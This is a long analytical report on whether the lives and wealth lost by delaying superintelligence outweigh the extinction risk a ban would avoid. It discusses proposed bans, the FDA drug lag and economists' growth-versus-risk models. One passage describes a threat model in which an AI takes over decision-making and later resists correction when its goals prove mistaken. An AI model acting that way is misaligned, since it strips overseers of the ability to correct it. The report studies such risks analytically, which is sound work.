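# The cost of delaying superintelligence as an argument against banning it

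## What a ban would postpone, and how the objection runs

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. A growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to ban it, mainly because they fear that people would lose control of it and that it could kill everyone. One objection is that a ban would delay the benefits of a superintelligence that did what people wanted. It could speed up medicine, perhaps enough to cure most diseases and reverse aging, and could make the world far richer. During the delay, people would continue to die of conditions it might have cured.

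In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts those deaths at 170,000 a day and compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Economists and philosophers who argue this way use the term "cost of delay" for the benefits lost because superintelligence arrives later. They claim that the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the harm avoided, which a person can believe while still thinking superintelligence quite dangerous.

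By late 2026 the dispute had reached legislatures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. More than 70 British MPs and peers backed a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, which the government called the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In November the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded both a pause and a ban (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*), while the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked only for talks on managing the risks and said that the aim was not to stop innovation (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urged a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight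 of AI risks*).

### What the proposals forbid and how each would end

The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed, some through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

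The statement is a single sentence and leaves much unspecified, including who would enforce the ban and who would decide that the consensus was broad enough. It sets no minimum term, so the ban could end within a year if scientists came to agree and the public supported them, or continue indefinitely if they never did. It covers only superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute maintains that less advanced AI tools could still bring large benefits, and the statement would not ban them.

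Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want a much more detailed ban. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's companion site includes an example treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its first article prohibits states from developing or deploying superintelligence, or permitting work that materially advances toward it. The treaty defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

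Nobody can reliably tell before training whether a system will meet that definition, so the ban would instead limit computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). States would have to prevent any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers would report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance to a new international agency, and could do smaller runs freely. The agency's council could grant exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

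This ceiling is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the drafters count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models, but developers could not build larger general ones. Besides superintelligence, the treaty would therefore postpone artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches humans across most intellectual work), and many of the improvements that would come before it. An objector can fairly count those delays against the treaty too.

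Article XV gives the treaty unlimited duration, though the drafters note that this is common and that such treaties do not necessarily last forever. The parties would hold a review conference every three years, but all of them would have to accept any change to the main text. A state could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large clusters of AI chips, so leaving would not free it to build. The drafters considered adding a shared plan for how AI development might eventually continue, but left it out because they thought it would be harder to agree on than stopping.

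MIRI's Technical Governance Team wrote that text as a preliminary draft, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain on the If Anyone Builds It site. The team published a fuller version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It keeps the same ceilings on computation, but runs in the middle band would need approval as well as a report. Large clusters of chips would be inspected, and the parties would restrict research into better training methods, since a fixed ceiling on computation limits AI capabilities less each year if algorithms keep improving. Narrow applications would stay legal, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation as examples.

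This agreement, too, has unlimited duration, and any amendment needs a consensus of its Executive Council, so at the start either Washington or Beijing alone could keep it in force. But in the report around the legal text, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving problems of alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the superintelligence. The last stage of their plan is the safe implementation of superintelligence. They list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities first among the proposal's downsides.

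### Never, decades later, or after a pause

None of these plans rules out ever building superintelligence. Yudkowsky, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, writes for himself and Soares that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It site, they say that it should not. But they have a very long delay in mind. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they suggest that eighty years "might well be enough", a figure based on the time since the first atomic bomb. Scher and colleagues say a halt could last decades. They concede that about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, but they favor preparing for a longer halt because nobody knows how hard the alignment problem is.

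Bostrom points out that the proposed treaty has unlimited duration, even though the people proposing it eventually want superintelligence. People dispute whether governments would ever lift such a ban, but a permanent ban, an eighty-year delay, and a pause of months or a few years are different policies. Some halts would be short whatever their sponsors wanted. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else reached the same point.

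About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. The assumption most generous to the objection is that a safe superintelligence would have ended all of these deaths on the day it came into use. On that assumption, a six-month pause would allow about 31 million deaths that superintelligence would have prevented, and a five-year pause about 310 million, a little under four percent of everyone now alive. The median age of the world's population is a little over thirty, so half of all living people would have to survive past 110 to see the end of an eighty-year pause. For nearly every adult alive today, a pause that long would be the same as a permanent ban, unless ordinary medicine advances a great deal in the meantime. A permanent ban would also deny superintelligence to everyone born later.

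The possible safety gains differ just as much, from some extra testing in six months to the growth of a mature science in eighty years. The objection could therefore succeed against a ban of several decades but fail against a two-year pause, so anyone arguing against a ban needs to specify its length. Bostrom's own models often favor a brief pause just before deployment.

The delay a ban causes starts on the date when superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, which nobody knows. A halt from 2027 to 2032 delays superintelligence by five years only if researchers resume exactly where they stopped. The delay may be shorter if safety work and permitted research continue during the halt, or longer if the laboratories lose their staff and funding.

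### Setting the loss against the risk

Most of the formal models simplify the arrival of superintelligence to a launch, a single moment at which it goes into full use. The chance that the launch kills everyone is the catastrophe probability, or P(doom). Let this be p₀ if the launch happens today and p₁ after a delay. Let V be the value of a launch today that goes well, let L be the part of that value which the delay destroys, and count a catastrophe as zero. Then:

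- launching now is worth (1 − p₀) × V
- launching later is worth (1 − p₁) × (V − L)

Both lines are expected values, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose V is 100 and the delay cuts the risk from 20 percent to 10. Launching now is worth 80. Waiting is worth 90 percent of 100 minus L, so waiting is better if L is below about 11. If the delay cuts the risk only to 18 percent, L must be below about 2.4.

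How far the risk falls depends on the rate of safety progress, which is the fraction by which each year of further work lowers the probability of catastrophe. At 10 percent a year, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year of waiting and to 10 percent after between six and seven years.

The case for delay depends on how high the risk is now, as well as on how much waiting would reduce it. Someone who puts today's risk at 95 percent and thinks waiting could reduce it to 10 percent should accept losing up to about 94 percent of the benefits of superintelligence by waiting, because a launch now has only a 5 percent chance of going well. Yudkowsky holds roughly this view. He grants that people would die because of a delay if superintelligence could be trusted to save them, but replies that, as things are, it would kill those same people.

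The calculation is different for a permanent ban, because no later launch benefits from the added safety. The choice is between launching and continuing without superintelligence. If a world without superintelligence is worth 30 on the same scale, a permanent ban is better than an immediate launch only when the probability of catastrophe is above 70 percent.

This does not settle what V and L should include. When the benefit is longer life, the models start from the mortality hazard, which is a person's chance of dying in a given year. If the hazard stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 1 percent a year gives a hundred more years on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of about 0.07 percent. If medicine could keep everyone at that level, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, and Bostrom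 uses this figure for life expectancy after a successful launch. Actual hazards rise steeply with age, so the old lose more than the young from the same delay.

Years of life also differ in quality. A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by its quality, with full health at 1. A treatment that lifts a patient from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years yields three QALYs, even if the patient lives no longer. By this measure, superintelligence could bring large gains even to people whose lives it did not lengthen, and they too would lose something if it were delayed.

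A discount rate counts later benefits for less than earlier ones. At 3 percent a year, a year of life fifty years from now counts for about 23 percent as much as a year today. At the same rate, forty more years of life, an ordinary remaining lifespan, count for about 23 present years, and an endless life counts for only about 33, less than one and a half times as much. People disagree about whether life itself should be discounted this way, and the choice can change the results.

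Diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of something adds less value than the one before, has a similar effect for another reason. An extra dollar, for example, means less to someone who is already rich. The same principle makes gambling everyone's present life on a very good future look worse. A person with forty years left might be offered a coin flip that gives eighty years on heads and immediate death on tails. The average is forty years either way, but few people would flip. If this person values a span of life by its square root, forty certain years are worth 6.3 and the gamble 4.5, and the chance of heads would have to exceed about 71 percent to make the flip attractive.

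To compare deaths with lost economic output, economists express both in money. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay per expected death avoided when they reduce small risks. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they prevent one expected death for $10 million, which is the value of a statistical life in that group. This value is based on small risks and may not apply to large ones. Those same people might all refuse a one-in-ten chance of death for $1 million, and launching superintelligence may involve a risk that large.

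The objection also depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is good or bad according to what it does for people who exist regardless of the choice. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too. Suppose we could either give everyone now alive ten more good years, after which humanity dies out childless, or give them nothing extra while humanity continues for thousands of generations. Someone with a strictly person-affecting view would pick the first, and someone with an impersonal view the second. The two views also disagree about how much a ban's length matters. If only people now alive count, an eighty-year ban is nearly as bad for most of them as a permanent one. If civilization could last a million years and all of its members count, eighty years is less than a hundredth of one percent of that time, and a ban that really does end after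 eighty years does almost no harm compared with a permanent one.

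## The case for speed: every year of delay costs lives

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, made a blunt version of the objection two years before the current proposals for a ban. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he describes medicine as "in the stone age" compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". His firm re-released a podcast episode about the essay (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) on January 1, 2026.

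Andreessen does not estimate how many people would die or weigh those deaths against any chance of catastrophe. He counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralize society about technology. He is writing about AI in general, so his charge would apply to a six-month pause, or a safety rule that delayed a single release, as much as to a ban on superintelligence. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and whether the lives AI could end should count too. The first question can now be partly answered. The sponsors of a ban would leave narrow medical tools legal, but MIRI's limits on computation would also stop larger general models that medical researchers could have used. The second question is harder for Andreessen, because if AI might kill people, speeding it up could also cause deaths.

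Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, makes a more careful argument. If a pause delayed major medical discoveries, such as cures for aging and ways to greatly extend healthy life, by even a decade, he writes, it "could contribute to the premature deaths of around a billion people alive today". In his view, many advocates of a pause would accept any harm to people alive today for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. They justify this by appealing to the interests of future generations, an argument he rejects. He concedes that a short pause of known length might do some good if it had no other drawbacks, but he expects a real one to require surveillance and coercion more burdensome than the controls on nuclear weapons. He considers acceleration morally acceptable as long as it is accompanied by adequate safety measures.

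In February 2026 Bostrom made the most prominent recent version of the argument. Replying to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He points out that most people who ever lived are already dead and that the rest of us will die within a few decades. He asks readers to imagine doctors regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost, or destroying every cell of a tumor without the side effects of chemotherapy. Unlike Andreessen, he accepts that superintelligence might kill everyone.

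People also dispute whether delaying a cure is the same as killing. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic argued that a cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. A supporter of acceleration replied that a government that stops AI companies from speeding up medicine is like someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head to prevent an operation. The surgeon comparison is closer, since a ban would use force against people who want to continue. But an operation endangers only the patient, who has usually agreed to it, while launching superintelligence would endanger everyone, including people who would refuse the risk. Governments often forbid people to endanger others, and few would call that murder even when the forbidden activity might have saved lives. It would therefore be wrong to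 call a ban murder, though the deaths still count against it.

### The drug lag

Andreessen's example of harmful caution is nuclear power. He argues that civilian reactors were held back by the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology must be shown to be safe before anyone uses it. Drug approval is a closer precedent, and economists have studied it for more than fifty years.

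Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to object. The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and put clinical trials under FDA control. Congress acted after thalidomide caused deformities in babies in Europe whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experimental use.

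In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure how the 1962 amendments affected the supply of new drugs. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs a year with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. The number had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, so Peltzman had to separate their effect from other causes. He fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model accounted for nearly all of the earlier fall and predicted a recovery to about 41 new drugs a year. Actual introductions were about 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

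A comparison with Britain supports the projection, which is fragile because it uses only fifteen yearly figures. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but about half as many in 1966–71. Peltzman took these figures from William Wardell. Critics of the FDA have used the title of Wardell's 1972 paper, "The Drug Lag", ever since.

Peltzman found little sign that the law had kept out mainly useless drugs, which would have made the drop in new drugs no great loss. If exaggerated advertising had fooled buyers before 1962, they should have abandoned many of the new drugs as they learned the truth, but demand hardly fell over the first four years. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect as the FDA's detailed review. An opponent of MIRI's treaty could similarly complain that a ceiling on computation would stop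 useful models along with dangerous ones. MIRI would reply that more computation generally makes a model more dangerous, so the ceiling would tend to stop the more dangerous models.

Peltzman estimated the benefits lost from new drugs at $300 million to $400 million a year. After allowing for money saved on ineffective drugs and for slightly higher prices, he compared the net loss to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all drug purchases. These sums measure consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value a product above its price, rather than deaths. But Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) described the $300–400 million as a cost "in terms of sickness and death". Peltzman warned that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, although he reported that a companion study of such drugs made the law look worse. Superintelligence could be far more harmful or beneficial than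 any drug he studied.

*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) compares drug approvals before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with the less regulated "off-label" uses that doctors choose. It concludes that the FDA "kills and harms, on net". *Peltzman Revisited*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. Manufacturers still tested those vaccines in large trials first, so the episode is evidence for faster testing but not for skipping tests.

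### Why nobody notices the deaths

Regulators have a reason to be more cautious than patients would want, because an official who approves a dangerous drug may lose a career, while one who delays a good drug for two years will rarely hear from the people it would have saved. A mother who took thalidomide could see what it had done to her child, and newspapers could print the photograph. When a patient died in 1968 because no company had developed the right drug, neither the family nor the doctor knew that a drug was missing, so they had nothing to complain about. The libertarian magazine Reason, summarizing Peltzman's companion study, predicted that the FDA would probably respond by disputing his premises or telling anecdotes about its successes.

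The deaths from a ban on superintelligence would be even harder to see. Economists could observe the drug lag partly because Britain was introducing drugs that the United States was not. No country has superintelligence, so there is nowhere to compare with, and the cures it might produce are only predicted.

The risks also differ. A regulator can withdraw a bad drug after it has injured some people, and the survivors can demand an inquiry, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would leave no one to withdraw it or to blame the official who allowed it. The fear of blame that makes drug regulators slow may therefore do much less to restrain the people who decide whether to launch a superintelligence.

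### How much safety a year must buy

The following calculation is this report's own. It starts from 62 million deaths a year, which is slightly low. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025, and the United Nations projections in *World death and birth rate* (Statistics Times, 2024) put 2026 at 63.6 million. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk means an expected 83 million deaths.

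Suppose that a successful superintelligence would prevent every death from the day of its launch, and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. In a year's delay, 62 million people would die whom it could have saved, about 0.75 percent of the world's 8.3 billion. The delay would therefore save lives on average only if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 2 percent to below 1.25 percent.

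This assumes that all deaths are preventable, that treatment reaches everyone immediately and that the launch succeeds. The break-even point moves when any of these assumptions changes:

| Assumption | Expected lives lost to a year's delay | Fall in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Every death preventable, starting at launch | 62 million | 0.75 points |
| A tenth of deaths preventable, starting at launch | 6.2 million | 0.075 points |
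| Every death preventable, starting ten years after launch | 75 million | 0.90 points |
| Every death preventable, starting at launch, but a 20 percent chance that an immediate launch kills everyone | 50 million | 0.60 points |

If superintelligence could prevent only a tenth of deaths, delaying it by a year would need to avert only about a 1 in 1,300 chance of extinction to break even in expected lives. Counting deaths rather than years of life lost may still overstate the case for speed. If superintelligence cured some diseases but did not slow aging, many of the people it saved would be old and have only a few more years to live, while extinction would also kill children.

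A ten-year lag between launch and cures raises the break-even point, because annual deaths rise as the world's population ages. With that lag, a launch in 2026 starts saving lives in 2036 and a launch in 2027 starts in 2037, so a one-year delay still means another full year of deaths. The United Nations projects 74.9 million deaths in 2036. Discounting those lives at 3 percent a year reduces the count to about 56 million and the break-even point to 0.67 points. The lag does make superintelligence less valuable overall, since about 685 million people would die from 2026 through 2035 even without a delay.

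For the same reason, if treatment spread slowly from rich countries to poor ones but eventually reached everyone, the loss would come later but would not be much smaller. If treatment never reached half of the people who needed it, the loss would be half as large. How soon the cures would come is a separate question.

A higher risk of catastrophe lowers the expected number of deaths from delay, because superintelligence saves the people who would have died during the year only if the launch goes well. If the risk is 20 percent, it has an 80 percent chance of saving the 62 million. If the risk is 50 percent, a year of delay breaks even by reducing that risk by just under 0.4 percentage points.

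Safety work also removes more risk when a launch would be more dangerous. If a year of work cuts the risk by a tenth of its current level, waiting a year saves lives whenever today's risk is above about 7 percent, even if superintelligence would prevent every death. If a year of work cuts it by only a hundredth, today's risk must be above about 43 percent for waiting to save lives. People disagree widely about which rate is closer to the truth.

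Barnett's figure of a billion deaths is too high for a decade-long delay that starts soon. At the present rate, 620 million people would die in ten years. United Nations projections for 2027 through 2036 add up to about 696 million deaths, and the total would not pass a billion until 2040, after fourteen years. Deaths in a single decade would reach a billion only if it began around 2054. These totals include deaths from all causes, so the number that better medicine could have prevented would be lower.

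The correction affects whether a ten-year pause could be worthwhile. If the delay cost a billion lives, it would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 12 percentage points to break even. If it cost 620 million to 696 million, a reduction of 7.5 to 8.4 points would be enough. Someone who puts today's risk at 10 percent could therefore justify the pause on the lower figures if it removed about four-fifths of that risk, but could not justify it on Barnett's figure of a billion. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could not justify it on any of these figures, if superintelligence really would prevent every death and only deaths among people now alive count.

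## Economists' models of growth against extinction risk

A ban would postpone wealth as well as cures, and a count of deaths leaves out the wealth. To weigh higher incomes against extinction, economists convert both into utility, a number for how good a person's life is. They then ask what an imaginary planner would choose in order to maximize expected utility. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked this about advanced AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

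### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, an AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for every year it runs, and each year it also has a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner decides how many years, T, to run it before shutting it off for good. Jones simplifies by making all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Either everyone dies, or everyone consumes the higher amount c from then on. Death counts as zero, so the planner looks for the T that maximizes:

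- e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

The first factor is the probability of survival. The second is the utility of consuming c, and c₀ is today's consumption.

Now suppose the planner considers running the AI for one more year. Consumption grows by about g × c. Each extra unit adds the marginal utility u′(c), so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The expected loss is δ × u(c), because with probability δ people lose everything. The planner should continue while the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by δ × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

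- stop when u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)) = g ÷ δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it for Americans today by valuing the life of a 40-year-old with forty years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

If the AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, growth divided by risk is 10. People currently value a year of life at 6 years of consumption, which is less than 10, so the planner should switch the AI on and run it until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the ratio is 5 and the planner should never switch it on. Jones says he made up both risk figures. He also chose a generous growth rate, five times the United States average over the past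 150 years.

How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a risk-aversion parameter, γ. When γ is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility no matter how rich people already are. When γ is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is set to 1, so utility is 6 now and can never pass 7.

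With log utility, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption has grown about 55-fold. At 10 percent a year that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent above today's. That takes 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of about 4 percent. With γ at 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2 percent.

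The gap between 40 years and 4.5 comes entirely from different assumptions about how much people would benefit from great wealth. A 55-fold rise in consumption increases the log planner's utility from 6 to 10. This barely justifies a one-in-three risk of extinction, because expected utility rises only from 6 to 6.7. The same rise in consumption increases the other planner's utility from 6 to 6.98. That planner can gain at most a sixth, which is too little to justify the same risk.

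Most empirical estimates of individual risk aversion put γ above 1. Jones also finds the log case unappealing because a planner with log utility would accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption.

The rule also gives different results for rich and poor people. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption. Under the rule, that person should accept the AI with a 2 percent yearly risk, while the average American should refuse it.

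### What longer lives do to the answer

Jones's second model has growth unfold over time and makes the choice all or nothing. The planner either adopts the AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The AI brings either 10 percent growth or, at the extreme, immediate infinite consumption. It may also halve mortality, so that people live 200 years on average. Jones calculates the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in each case:

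| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk of extinction, but halving mortality raises it to more than a quarter. This is because additional goods are worth less to people who already have plenty, as a second car is worth less than the first, but a second century of life may be worth about as much as the first. Jones says longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change how long people live.

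The jump is this large because of how he discounts the future. He uses a rate of 1 percent a year, and the 1 percent annual chance of dying brings the total to 2 percent. At that rate, an endless stream of equally good years is worth 50 present years. Halving mortality lowers the total rate to 1.5 percent and raises the stream's value to about 67. A 75 percent chance of 67 is worth the same as a certain 50, so longer life alone justifies an extinction risk of up to 25 percent. Faster growth adds the last few percentage points.

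Jones expected that caring more about the distant future would make the planner more cautious, and it does when AI doesn't extend lives. When he lowers the discount rate to slightly below zero, before allowing for mortality, the extinction risk the planner would accept for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

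That 91 percent is a poor basis for judging a temporary ban, because the planner's only alternative is never to adopt the AI. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further before applying cutoffs like his. A launch that meets such a cutoff is better than a permanent ban but may still be worse than a later launch.

Jones's equations can be used to compare launching now with never launching and with launching later. If γ = 2, superintelligence brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality, and launching today carries a 20 percent extinction risk, then launching now is better than never launching, because the risk is well under the 29 percent cutoff. But waiting five years would be better still if it brought the risk below about 18.7 percent.

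In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, since each person faces the same odds. Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all of his cutoffs.

### Paying to reduce the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mainly by cutting back their own economic activity. Jones uses this example to show that a rich country will bear large costs to avoid a small risk of death, but he does not claim that Americans gave up the right amount.

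If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger is ten to twenty years away, spreading that sum over those years would take 5 to 10 percent of income a year. How much people should pay depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive today. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and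 zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that 1 percent of American GDP would be more than $310 billion a year and that the right amount is far above present spending.

People can also gain safety by delaying superintelligence and giving up some output, and lost output made up most of the Covid cost too. By Jones's reasoning, a delay that lowered extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth up to $100,000 to the average American.

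The utility functions in his first paper give a rough estimate of the loss from a delay. Suppose a successful AI would raise growth from 2 percent to 10, and a person has forty years left to live. A one-year delay would leave this person almost 8 percent poorer in every later year than they would be without it. With γ at 2 and no discounting, those losses add up to about 0.8 of a year's present consumption, or 0.3 percent of the value of the forty years. If the extinction risk is small to begin with, the delay breaks even if it lowers that risk by about 0.3 percentage points. With log utility, the break-even is about 1 point. Lost growth alone may therefore be a smaller loss than the deaths during the year, for which the break-even was 0.75 points if superintelligence would have prevented all of them.

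Jones's results also suggest how much extra time is worth when people use it for safety work. If the danger is twenty years away instead of ten, optimal spending falls from 15.8 percent of GDP a year to 10.2 percent, and the remaining risk falls from 0.67 percent to 0.62 percent. The improvement is small because, in his baseline, no amount of spending can reduce half of the risk. If safety work doesn't reduce the risk at all, neither the spending nor the extra time has any value.

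### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far more cautious conclusion than Jones. They argue that growth can explode only if machines take over high-level decisions as well as ordinary work, because slow human managers and officials would otherwise limit it. The same takeover creates the danger, because people could no longer correct an AI whose goals differed from their own. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year without a takeover and might grow by 30 percent with one.

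Their preferred planner has a γ of 1.5 and discounts the future at 3 percent a year. This planner should accept the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limit rises to about 45 percent with log utility and falls to roughly 1 in 87,000 with γ at 2.

The low figures depend heavily on how Growiec and Prettner measure utility, which they set to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive. Assuming that today's consumption is 47,000 times that minimum reproduces their results almost exactly. At γ = 1.5, this ratio puts life today within half a percent of the best that any amount of wealth could make it, so there is almost nothing to gain by taking a risk. It also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses 6, based on the values that American agencies apply. Using 6 in the same calculation, with everything else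 unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

That is a reason to distrust the 0.28 percent figure, but not to dismiss the paper. Jones assumes the danger ends once people survive the launch. Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts out serving people well and causes a catastrophe decades later, perhaps because it resists correction when its original goals turn out to be mistaken. Their preferred planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly danger kept rising as consumption grew, this planner would never accept the AI.

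Their case for safety spending is less sensitive to the choice of γ. Even a planner with log utility would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. But their main results leave out cures and longer lives, which Jones found could matter more than any amount of growth. Bostrom accepts much higher risks partly because his timing model starts from those longer lives.

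### What happens while people wait

Jones's first model assumes that consumption stops growing once the AI is turned off, which makes stopping look worse than it would be, because ordinary growth would continue. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, assumes instead that the economy grows by 2 percent a year without AI. With nearly log utility, 10 percent growth with AI and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. It falls because the AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth, and extinction would destroy a future that would have been richer even without AI. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 to 4 percent, the planner should not run the AI at all.

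Houlden also tests a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. He assumes safety work during the pause lowers the yearly risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause is worthwhile only when utility is close to logarithmic, and even then only if the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. It raises the expected value of the future by 3.27 percent in the best case and lowers it by about 0.4 percent in the worst cases.

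The more cautious planners gain less from the pause because they would run this AI for only two to four years. Their total risk is therefore small, and cutting it by a tenth lowers it by a few tenths of a percentage point at most. A log planner would run the AI for decades and so has much more risk to remove.

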